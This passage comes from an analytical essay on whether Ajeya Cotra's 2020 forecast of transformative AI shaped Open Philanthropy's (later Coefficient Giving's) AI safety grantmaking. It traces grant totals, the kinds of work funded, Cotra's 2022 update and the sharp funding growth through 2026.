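The rise therefore came in roughly the two years after Cotra's report, when an effect of the report should appear. The 2015 to 2021 trend gives one estimate of what spending would have been without the report. In 2020 prices, spending in 2022 was about $64 million, close to the trend value of $68 million. In 2023 it was about half the trend value. This comparison is slightly biased against finding an effect, because the trend includes 2021, which came after the report.

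Forecasters in July 2022 did not expect a sharp acceleration in spending either. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* extrapolated the trend to $105 million for 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected only $70 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy committed in 2022.

### What else changed

Many of the organisations that received grants in 2022 were new. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety all started in 2021 or 2022, and together they received $19 million of that year's $72 million. Open Philanthropy could not have funded them in 2019, however soon it expected transformative AI. Cotra had said in early 2021 that a shortage of people to fund was the main limit on spending, and these new groups helped relieve it. Her report may have affected the totals indirectly by encouraging some of their founders or staff. GPT-3, released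 the same year as the report, may also have encouraged them.

Staff numbers do not track the AI total very closely. Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI grants as a programme officer since at least 2017, left by May 2021, so Open Philanthropy increased its AI grants with few technical specialists to investigate them. Open Philanthropy then more than doubled its total staff to about 110 over 2022 and 2023, but the AI total was lower at the end of that period. New grantmakers need time to find and investigate projects, so the hiring is more likely to have affected grants in 2024. Berger reported that staff numbers rose again that year to nearly 150.

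The donors' wealth probably helped raise AI grants in 2021, when giving to causes unrelated to AI was also rising. In 2022 AI grants stayed well above their pre-report average even as the donors' assets fell by half, perhaps because staff had planned or promised many of the grants earlier. The loss of assets may have contributed to the lower total in 2023.

FTX also makes the 2022 total harder to interpret. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, though some of that money may never have reached grantees. The fund could have reduced Open Philanthropy's spending by supporting good projects itself, or increased it by encouraging people to start new ones. FTX's collapse should have pushed Open Philanthropy's 2023 total up, but the pause and the higher bar pushed it down.

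### How much nine yearly totals can show

With so few years of data, even a large change is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* found that annual totals grew by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, but this trend explained only 42% of the variation in the totals. A typical year was about $26 million above or below the trend line. The 95% range for the trend runs from a fall of $3 million a year to a rise of $22 million a year.

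The analysis reported 90% confidence that yearly giving had grown, based on a misreading of its p-value of 0.11. If there were no trend, totals this scattered would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time, which does not imply a 90% chance that the trend is real. Few people doubt that Open Philanthropy gave more to AI in 2021 than in 2015, and a test for growth doesn't show whether that growth changed after September 2020.

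The gap between average annual grant totals before and after the report is also weak evidence of the report's influence. The yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 have a standard deviation of about $31 million. With six years before the report and three after it, the averages would have to differ by roughly $50 million to stand out clearly from that variation. The gap is at least $28 million and may well be larger, but it is probably below $50 million. Even a $50 million gap would not separate the report's effect from the effects of the new organisations and the change in the donors' wealth, because all three changes happened at about the same time.

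It is also unclear how the report should have affected the totals. Cotra's forecast supported a bet that Open Philanthropy had already made, so its AI spending would probably have kept growing even if nobody there had read the report. The totals cannot show how much the organisation would have spent if her median had been 2035 instead of 2050.

Comparing AI with another cause is more informative, because some influences affect both. Biosecurity was funded from the same fortune and faced the same higher bar for grants after FTX collapsed, but a forecast of transformative AI gave much less reason to fund it. According to 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement spent $41 million on biosecurity and $40 million on AI in 2019. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity and $168 million to AI safety. The 2019 figures cover more donors and the 2024 AI figure includes field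 building, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than five to one. Something specific to AI seems to have attracted the money, and beliefs about timelines are an obvious candidate, but by 2024 staff had also seen ChatGPT and had more AI projects to choose from.

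## What kinds of AI work were funded

The kinds of work Open Philanthropy funded also suggest which dates it was planning for, since some grants produce results within months and others take a generation. Cotra told Filan that the slowest work would have become "marginally more attractive" if she had found no plausible story for arrival within 30 years. This work included programmes for high-school students, long attempts to influence political parties, and broad education in rationality and the principles of effective altruism, which she thought would take a generation to have its full effect.

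Open Philanthropy would have talked less about AI because it would have had few specific requests to make. Machine learning researchers and doctoral students would no longer have been its main audience, and Cotra thought it would have needed to reach people whose children might be AI researchers in 25 or 30 years.

Very little of Open Philanthropy's AI money from 2015 to 2024 went to slow, broad projects. It did fund a few, such as debate camps, but under a separate category for growing the effective altruism community. Its main AI grants went to people who were already working on AI or AI policy, or were training to. This pattern fits a funder that took seriously the possibility of transformative AI arriving within 30 years, but much of it was in place before Cotra's report.

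### Universities and doctoral students

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy promised $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about and move into AI safety, and would firmly establish the subject within machine learning. It had also found that successful philanthropic efforts to build fields often included new academic centres. The write-up's only forecast is a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation, and it gives no date for transformative AI.

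The centre's funding more than doubled after Cotra's report. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) describes a renewal for another five years, now totalling $12 million, for more research and student training.

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students. In 2018 it chose seven in machine learning from more than 180 applicants and promised them about $1.2 million over five years. It let them decide which research would be most valuable. In the announcement, it said only that AI "may eventually" change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

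Open Philanthropy funded eight more students in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, 2019) and ten in 2020. After the report came out, it picked four students from 397 applicants in 2021 (Open Philanthropy, 2021) and eleven more joined in 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*, 2022). The five classes had 40 students and cost about $8.7 million. Every class got five years of support, so Open Philanthropy did not drop or shorten this programme, one of its slower AI programmes, in response to the forecast.

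Even slow work can produce results fairly soon. Ruth Fong, one of the 2018 fellows, was then an Oxford doctoral student studying how to explain what happens inside neural networks. By April 2022 she was at Princeton and receiving an Open Philanthropy grant to research the same subject.

Open Philanthropy also funded technical safety research before the report. It gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2016 it had given the institute only $500,000 because it was unconvinced by the institute's approach and found the quality of the technical work hard to judge.

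### The OpenAI grant

The large-grant write-up that uses timelines most explicitly dates from March 2017, three and a half years before Cotra released her forecast. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

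Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were among the field's leaders and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

Open Philanthropy explained in its write-up why the grant was so much larger than its others for AI. It thought the cause would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner". In that case, it thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This argument rests on the chance that transformative AI comes early, so it applies whether the median forecast is 2040 or 2060.

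Another reason, which has little to do with an early date, is that Open Philanthropy found it very hard to predict or plan more than ten years ahead and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would help it react to many possible futures. It gave the same reason for much of its other AI work, which aimed to build a field that could respond to whatever happened.

Cotra later told Filan that a good case for AI arriving within 10 to 20 years would justify bets on particular institutions. Open Philanthropy had already made such a bet without her report, granting $30 million to OpenAI. Its belief that AI might come soon and its belief that OpenAI would matter were not fully independent. Its view of which organisations mattered came largely from its technical advisers, and one of them, Dario Amodei, had also been one of the main advisers behind Karnofsky's 10% estimate. Amodei and another adviser,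 Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its write-up of the grant.

### Advice for governments

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant before the report created CSET, a think tank on technology and national security. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists the grant as $55 million over five years, made in January 2019. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation.

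The write-up does not predict when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy argued that giving policymakers good advice "over the long run" was among the most promising ways to reduce the risks, and that demand for government action would grow if AI kept advancing quickly. It said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. It also worried that CSET might attract regulation too early, and that the grant itself might be premature because the risks were still poorly understood. These worries make more sense for a funder who thinks there is probably still plenty of time before transformative AI arrives.

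Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET in 2021, after the report. CSET said the new grant was $42 million, while the grants database lists $38.9 million. CSET expected the grant to last through 2025.

How soon policy research becomes useful depends on when politicians want it. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, posted within a few months of Cotra's report, opens with a 1991 study of Soviet nuclear weapons from a task force funded by two foundations. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Within three or four weeks, the senators had built a consensus for a law that later paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. A think tank can therefore be useful almost immediately if its experts are in place when a crisis comes, so founding one is reasonable whether advanced AI is expected soon or much later.

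The same post predicts important AI capabilities in "the coming decades" but gives no probabilities. It lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that staff made at least partly to improve AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. It attributes changes in yearly spending to the staff time available and especially to which opportunities turned up, so the jump in 2020 may not have been a response to Cotra's internal draft of November 2019.

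Staff were also unsure which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. The post illustrates how much such doubt can matter with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. That grant is worth 40 units on average, but only 20 if it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. An earlier arrival date would have made the question more urgent, but it would not have helped staff decide which policies to support.

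### Faster work after 2020

Redwood Research, a new non-profit working on AI alignment, was one of the biggest recipients in the years after the report. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems more capable than their designers to try to do what the designers intended. Open Philanthropy made four grants to Redwood totalling $9.4 million in 2021. In August 2022 it promised another $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year, roughly three times the rate of the Berkeley renewal. It later added $5.3 million. On its public pages, Open Philanthropy describes Redwood's purpose in two or three sentences and doesn't mention timelines.

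In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, with up to $1 million for each project over at most two years. It was interested in four subjects:

- measuring and forecasting risks;
- improving the feedback people give to AI systems during training;
- interpretability, which is the study of how neural networks work inside;
- making AI systems truthful and honest.

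The call focused on scenarios where advanced AI is built from large neural networks. This bet on one kind of design is easier to justify if transformative AI may come within a few decades.

This call is the clearest written link between Cotra's report and a set of grants. An incomplete draft that Open Philanthropy posted for comment, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), says it is plausible that AI will do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people "later this century". A footnote cites Cotra's report first, followed by two other Open Philanthropy reports and Karnofsky's essays. However, like Karnofsky's case for the most important century, this claim depends only on AI possibly arriving before 2100, not on it probably arriving by 2050. The report helped explain to applicants why alignment mattered, but nothing in the passage suggests that the report's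 dates determined the two-year limit or the choice of subjects.

In April 2022 the call led to $16.6 million in grants, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Nearly all of the 24 named recipients were at universities. Eight worked on truthful AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring and forecasting risks. The projects were short, but many recipients were professors who could later train students in the subject, so the grants could also help the field grow.

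Other grants funded work to improve forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records $1.96 million for Epoch, which studies trends in machine learning and tries to forecast transformative AI. Open Philanthropy then gave Epoch another $6.9 million. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), which announces a further renewal, dates that grant to April 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave Epoch $189,000 to conduct its own "worldview investigations."

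Of the work Open Philanthropy funded, Epoch's probably comes closest to what the report needed, because better data on algorithmic progress, hardware prices or training budgets would improve the next forecast. The earlier grantee Cotra had mentioned to Filan was tracing how fast particular algorithms had improved since about 1950. For some problems, such as sorting, existing algorithms already match the proven limit on how slowly the number of steps can grow with the number of items, so little progress is left. Open Philanthropy was already interested in forecasting before Cotra's report, and in 2016 and 2018 it funded AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about future progress.

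### Benchmarks for AI agents

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for tests of AI agents, language models connected to tools such as web browsers so that they can carry out long tasks. According to the call, some experts predicted that agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks "within five to twenty years", while others expected the technology to stall after a modest effect on the economy. Existing tests could not settle the disagreement because most consisted of self-contained questions, games or simple web searches.

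Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks made of real professional tasks, the hardest of which would take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted the tasks to vary in difficulty and allow partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually and give some warning. Ideally, a high score would make sceptics take near-term risks more seriously, and a low score would reassure people who expected disaster soon.

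The grants lasted six months to two years and totaled $25 million by the time the call closed in July 2024. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid out $2 million through a companion call for research on what language models might do in the real world "over the next few years".

The benchmarks are good evidence that by 2023 staff were planning for the early arrival of transformative AI, since a funder sure that nothing transformative would happen before 2050 would have had little use for such urgent measurements. But they are weak evidence that the 2020 report was the reason, because the call came after GPT-4 and Open Philanthropy said that much of its view about how soon agents might have these abilities came from informal discussions with AI researchers.

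The table compares the main kinds of work. The times to useful results are rough estimates based on what each grant paid for.

| Work | Awarded | Amount | Time to useful results | Began before the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley centre | 2016, 2021 | $5.6 million, $12 million | A few years for research, 10 or more for new professors | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Immediate access, with most of the value if AI came early | Yes |
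| Doctoral fellowships | 2018–2022 | $8.7 million | 5 to 10 years | Yes |
| CSET | 2019, 2021 | $55 million, about $40 million | From about a year, depending on demand for advice | Yes |
| Redwood Research | From 2021 | $25.4 million | 1 to 3 years | No |
| Alignment call | 2022 | $16.6 million | Up to 2 years for projects, longer for students | No |
| Epoch | 2022, 2023 | $8.9 million | Months to 2 years | No |
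| Agent benchmarks | 2023–2024 | $25 million | 6 months to 2 years | No |

The kinds of work that Open Philanthropy added after 2020 generally pay off sooner than the older kinds. Cotra's probability for 2036 was lower than several colleagues' best guesses, so her numbers, taken literally, were a reason to favour work that pays off slightly later. The shift should therefore not be credited to her dates. The supply of projects also changed. Redwood and Epoch were new, and earlier there had been no useful language-model agents to test.

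### From the report to Cotra's own programmes

The report may have affected grants more through what Cotra learned while writing it than through the dates it forecast. She told Filan that the contacts and intuitions about machine learning she had gained gave her a "warm start" on the research ideas she was developing in May 2021, though the dates did not generate those ideas.

The contacts mattered because Cotra was not a technical safety researcher. She relied on researchers to criticise her ideas and hoped that those she convinced would change their own work or what they told their students to do.

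One of Cotra's ideas was to practise supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. For example, people with no legal training might try to get honest and useful legal advice from a language model that knows the law better than they do. Cotra thought models were just becoming good enough for such experiments. Even if a simple method worked, AI companies would still need experience in training human judges and breaking hard evaluations into easier parts. A few months later, the call for alignment proposals listed human feedback as one of its four subjects. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Asya Bergal, posting as abergal, 2021) lists Cotra as a co-author of that part.

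Cotra also wanted "fire alarms" for dangerous AI. She thought researchers could design measurements that would trigger agreed precautions, for instance when models became good enough at contributing to AI research. Yudkowsky had argued that there would be no clear warning before a model became powerful enough to cause human extinction, but Cotra thought this was far from obvious. Two and a half years later she led the call for agent benchmarks, which had a similar purpose. Through it, Open Philanthropy (2024) gave about $1.05 million to the Algorithmic Research Group to measure how much agents could speed up AI research.

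Neither idea depends on a median forecast of 2050. Warnings are more useful when the arrival date is very uncertain, as it was in Cotra's forecast, but she would probably have had the same contacts and much the same ideas if her report's median had been 2035.

### Why the content of grants is an imperfect test

Field building can make sense under both a 10-year and a 30-year forecast for transformative AI. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2021 would have five years to contribute after graduating if transformative AI arrived in 2031. If it arrived in 2051, the graduate would have 25 years and could also train other researchers. A fellowship may be a good grant in either case, so Open Philanthropy's funding of fellowships is weak evidence of which date it expected.

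The lack of high-school programmes is more informative. A 16-year-old in 2021 would finish a doctorate in about 2032, too late for 2035 but early enough for 2050. Even so, the lack of such programmes is mainly evidence that Open Philanthropy did not believe AI was impossible within 30 years, a belief Karnofsky and Cotra had both rejected before most of these grants were made. It is much weaker evidence of whether the median forecast was 2035 or 2050, because someone with either median should see some chance of both early and late arrival, and might sensibly fund both quick and slow work.

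The lack of predicted dates in the write-ups is also weak evidence. Staff other than the grant investigators wrote several of the pages, and grantees often reviewed them before publication. Open Philanthropy said that explaining its full thinking on the OpenAI grant would be "prohibitively difficult". CSET needed the trust of defence and intelligence officials, who might have found a prediction of transformative AI by 2036 eccentric. Staff may therefore have had reasons to leave such predictions out even if they believed them.

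## Shorter timelines and faster spending since 2022

In August 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on her forecast, Cotra published an update that moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Open Philanthropy's AI grants later grew several times over, but most of that growth came in 2025 and 2026, when staff had newer reasons to expect transformative AI soon.

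### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

Cotra's most important change was to lower the bar for calling a model transformative. She no longer required a "virtual human" and thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers, because it would help build better models. For example, if the field would otherwise need ten years to learn how to train an AI scientist, models that made its work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

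The lower bar reduced two of Cotra's inputs, model size and effective horizon. A model that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates them all. AI development also suits a short horizon, partly because there is so much code to learn from. Cotra had favoured longer horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model must be able to master unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do. To train that ability, each example might have to be a complete course of learning that would take a person hours or longer. She had seen little evidence that such training was getting cheaper, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it.

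She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, so with her other inputs unchanged, training it would take about a thirtieth of the computation needed at the middle of her old short-horizon range.

Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. Correcting that error alone moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier, if algorithms and hardware each become twice as good every two and a half years and budgets double every two years. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

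One of Cotra's revisions pointed to a later date for transformative AI. Chinchilla, a new study of scaling, found that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than she had assumed. Since she based the model's size on the brain, more data meant more computation to train it. A reader objected that the study had shown developers how to get better results from the same computation, which should bring transformative AI closer. Cotra's adjustment makes sense only if a transformative model must be about as large as the brain and trained in the most efficient way, and the reader thought this relied far too heavily on the biological comparison.

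Other readers questioned the early years of Cotra's forecast. She gave a 10% chance by 2026, then added only five percentage points over the next four years and 20 over the following six. She agreed that 10% looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She also warned that her social circle favoured short timelines, while her reputation gave her an incentive to change her mind too slowly.

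### What the update implied for spending

Cotra's new figures imply that transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, has about a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, a little over 4% a year until 2036 and about 6% a year until 2040. The first two rates are below the break-even rate in the simplest spending example above, so the funder in that example should still save until the mid-2030s.

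The best spending rate is higher in more realistic models, but the effect of shortening the median timeline by ten years varies between them. In the example with diminishing returns, shortening it from 28 years to 18 raises the best share to spend each year from 1.4% to 3.4%. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best rate only from about 10% to 12% if the problem is of medium difficulty.

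At the time, Cotra thought the ten-year change in her median should in theory move money to AI from causes such as biosecurity. She did not expect it to affect the AI budget in practice, because even on its earlier views Open Philanthropy had wanted to spend more on AI than it was spending, but it lacked people to find and assess grants. She expected the biggest change in her own behaviour to be that she would stress urgency more forcefully when trying to recruit people.

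### Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson dropped her assumption that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models their progress as depending on how much the world spends on research and how much of that research AI can do.

The model measures the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the quality of the algorithms. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold each year during this period and might grow a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and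 two years at hundredfold growth.

Some of the speed comes from AI doing part of AI research, which lets people concentrate on the rest. Davidson estimated that progress would be about 1.3 times as fast if AI did 20% of the tasks and about 1.8 times as fast if it did 40%. In his simulations, this feedback made the period about 2.5 times shorter. He gave the period a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and a 25% chance of lasting less than one.

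This work gave Davidson several reasons to expect human-level AI sooner, although he still thought it unlikely by 2030 and estimated that training it would take 10^36 operations, well above Cotra's short and medium anchors. He reasoned that for human-level AI not to arrive until 2060, there would have to be no AI before 2040 good enough to attract the investment and do the research that would produce human-level AI within 20 years. Such a long delay is much less likely than a simple projection to 2060 suggests.

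Davidson drew no conclusions about grants. But if his three-year estimate is right, a funder saving money for Karnofsky's "crunch time" might have to spend most of it in less time than many organisations need to hire and train staff. That would be a reason to build organisations early, even for a funder that still expects transformative AI in the 2040s.

### Moskovitz on underfunding

In February 2023 Karnofsky announced that he would take leave to work directly on AI safety, with Berger running Open Philanthropy alone. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the decade, a chance he put below 50% but still found uncomfortably high. He later said he made the move partly because of timelines, and partly because of the opportunities he saw and the stage Open Philanthropy had reached.

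A reader asked whether longtermist giving might decrease under Berger, who had mostly worked on global health. Moskovitz replied on 25 February that he expected an increase. He thought they were "currently underfunding x-risk" (existential risk), and said the others mostly agreed. His reasons were that the FTX fund was gone and that he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years". He added that they had not reached their full theoretical budget the year before anyway.

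Moskovitz was describing his own beliefs and his own money, so this is unusually direct evidence that timelines affected how much he wanted to give. It does not show that Cotra changed his mind, since his five years began around 2018 and he named no forecast. The unspent budget also supports Cotra's claim that money was not the main limit.

### Why spending did not rise at once

AI grants nevertheless fell in 2023. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, Cotra said that by 2023 everyone who had worked on the technical AI safety portfolio had left, some for the FTX Foundation, and the portfolio had no leader.

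Cotra had made no grants in her first six years. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose promised grants had disappeared, and she made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She disliked having to decide so quickly. She recalled that most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 had depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted staff to be able to explain how a line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and why it might succeed.

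Cotra took charge of the portfolio in late 2023. She mostly kept the old method for renewals and familiar applicants, and saved her more in-depth work for the call for proposals on agent benchmarks. She was fairly happy with the result, but acknowledged that a critic could say she might have made twice as many grants across ten subjects with less work on each. She also struggled to delegate, and after Karnofsky left she missed having a manager who would argue with her about the substance of her work. She began a four-month break in September 2024 and told 80,000 Hours that her approach had not been "a wild success".

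Technical safety grants came to only $46 million in 2024, the same as the database's figure for all AI grants in 2023. Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast, was in charge of them for most of that year. Staff shortages and her preference for a small number of well-understood grants explain the low total better than a lack of concern about timelines, since she had publicly moved her median to 2040. Karnofsky left partly because of shorter timelines, and his departure may have slowed grants further at first.

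Berger was less convinced than Cotra that AI would keep advancing quickly. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 annual letter, he recalled that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he had begun each of the previous few years half-expecting progress to slow. His doubts may have made the organisation less eager to hurry, though he did not mention holding back any AI funding because of them.

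### From $168 million to more than $1 billion

Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving, reported in September 2026 that the organization had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Spending on technical research grew fastest in 2025, rising from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Berger's letter. If the two accounts define technical safety in the same way, it made up about 60% of that year's increase. Berger attributed the rise to a detailed call for proposals, a quicker approval process and better AI models, which had made safety experiments more practical. Staff concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked promising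 research directions. Even a funder with long AI timelines would have that reason to give more.

The table lists statements about AI progress by the funder's staff and donor alongside the amounts the funder committed. The 2024 to 2026 totals include field building and unpublished grants that the earlier database figures leave out.

| Year | Stated belief | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cotra moves her median to about 2040 | $72 million |
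| 2023 | Moskovitz says his timelines have shortened; Karnofsky thinks arrival within the decade possible | $46 million |
| 2024 | Berger half-expects progress to slow | $168 million |
| 2025 | Cotra expects AI that beats every human expert at remote work, probably in the early 2030s | $351 million |
| 2026 | Oehlsen thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years | More than $1 billion expected |

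Grants also became much larger. By September 2026, more than half of all the organisation's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks dated from that year. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

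These commitments cover several years, so their totals overstate how quickly the money reaches researchers. Even so, Redwood's new grant is worth at least $35 million a year, compared with about $7 million a year under its August 2022 grant. Coefficient Giving said Epoch's grant was more than double what it had given Epoch over the previous four years, so Epoch's yearly funding rose at least 2.7-fold.

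Grantmakers encouraged organisations they trusted to ask for more money, including for bigger computing budgets and competitive salaries. They also shortened their investigations, and a typical grant came to need active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after his first conversation with staff, Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, was approved for $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

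The funder also began looking for people to found organisations it thought should exist, rather than only waiting for good applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, calls for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Oehlsen thought many suitable founders were working at AI companies. Berger noted that seeking out founders takes far more staff time per dollar at the start.

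Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and try to do work that is useful across a range of arrival dates. Zabel's team is the clearest example of timelines changing the organisation's work, because it would have little purpose if transformative AI were very unlikely to arrive before the mid-2030s.

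### Staff time as the limit

Even Berger did not foresee how much AI giving would increase in 2026. In March he warned that it might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might focus on new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By May, the funder expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026. Such a large change in two months suggests that nobody had calculated the year's total far in advance from a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

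The May figure appeared in an advertisement for grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team leader who wrote it said that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The team leader also said that shorter timelines had led staff to put more effort into finding founders, and that they had closed a call for proposals to do so.

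Scott Alexander was puzzled, and named five AI safety organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people for a month or two to investigate such groups and allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that the Fund might be doing harm if the job was too hard to do well in so little time.

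The team leader replied that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons:

- It might want other funders, whose money was scarcer.
- Extra spending might be useful but fall below the funding bar.
- It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff could not keep rechecking every grantee.
- It might be waiting in the queue for a renewal or an expansion.

He added that many of the new staff would work on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes much more time than judging applications.

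The first two reasons count against Alexander's argument, but the last two support much of it, because they describe grants that might clear the bar if someone had time to look. Quick investigations could allow some of those grants to be made, with a greater risk of mistakes. Shorter timelines make that risk more worth taking. In the simple spending example, a dollar delayed for a year gains about 3% in value if the median arrival date is 30 years away and loses about 9% if it is five years away.

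By September, Coefficient Giving had cut its own approval steps, as Alexander's argument would suggest, but Oehlsen still called staff time the main limit on the organisation's impact, much the same shortage Cotra had described in 2022. Even so, staff were committing about six times as much money as in 2024, which suggests that larger grants and simpler procedures had eased the shortage considerably.

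### How much of the increase timelines explain

Oehlsen considered the AI work urgent, first because many experts, herself included, had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and second because many new donors might soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. She also thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI was a long way off.

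The second reason does not depend on when AI arrives. Programmes can take years to grow. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for a few students, and its first cohort had five fellows. By early 2026 it had a few dozen staff and ran cohorts of around 100. A funder that expected a large increase in donations in 2028 would want to start building such programmes now, even if its median estimate for AI's arrival was 2060.

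The amount of new funding will depend on the stock market. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the prospective funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two AI companies listing their shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) reported that one of them, Anthropic, had listed by late November. Chen also suspected that existing funders such as Moskovitz had much of their wealth invested in AI.

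If so, progress in AI shortens timelines and makes safety donors richer at the same time. Either effect would increase spending, so spending data alone can't easily separate them. A fall in AI share prices would leave donors with less to give, but people would probably also expect transformative AI later. One of Chen's commenters suggested that the lost money would therefore matter less.

Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026, at least a fivefold increase. AI grants were on course to rise about sixfold. The gap between these growth rates should be wider if beliefs about AI drove only the AI budget, but biosecurity is a poor control because its staff also worry about AI. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals predicted unprecedented progress in AI and listed viruses engineered with AI tools among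 the biggest threats.

Global health is a better comparison because malaria nets save lives regardless of when transformative AI arrives. Its funding also grew quickly. The $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 was nearly six times the original plan and about as large as the expected AI total. In August 2026, the same month as the $352 million for AI, the funder made a record grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Farm animal welfare grants were also growing significantly.

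Expectations about AI had some effect even on global health spending. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10–30 million for research and policy on how advances in AI will affect health, especially in poorer countries. That is at most 3% of the GiveWell commitment, so it explains little of the growth. Much of the increase across all these causes probably came from having a richer donor who wanted to give faster and from the prospect of more donors. Shorter timelines better explain the changes specific to AI, such as Zabel's team and the search for founders. They probably also raised total AI spending, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

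### The evidence behind today's timelines

Neither Oehlsen nor Berger cites the 2020 report as a reason for shorter timelines. Oehlsen points to coding agents, rapid gains in AI capabilities, AI companies' growing revenue and her own daily use of AI. A few years earlier, the lack of such revenue had reassured Cotra.

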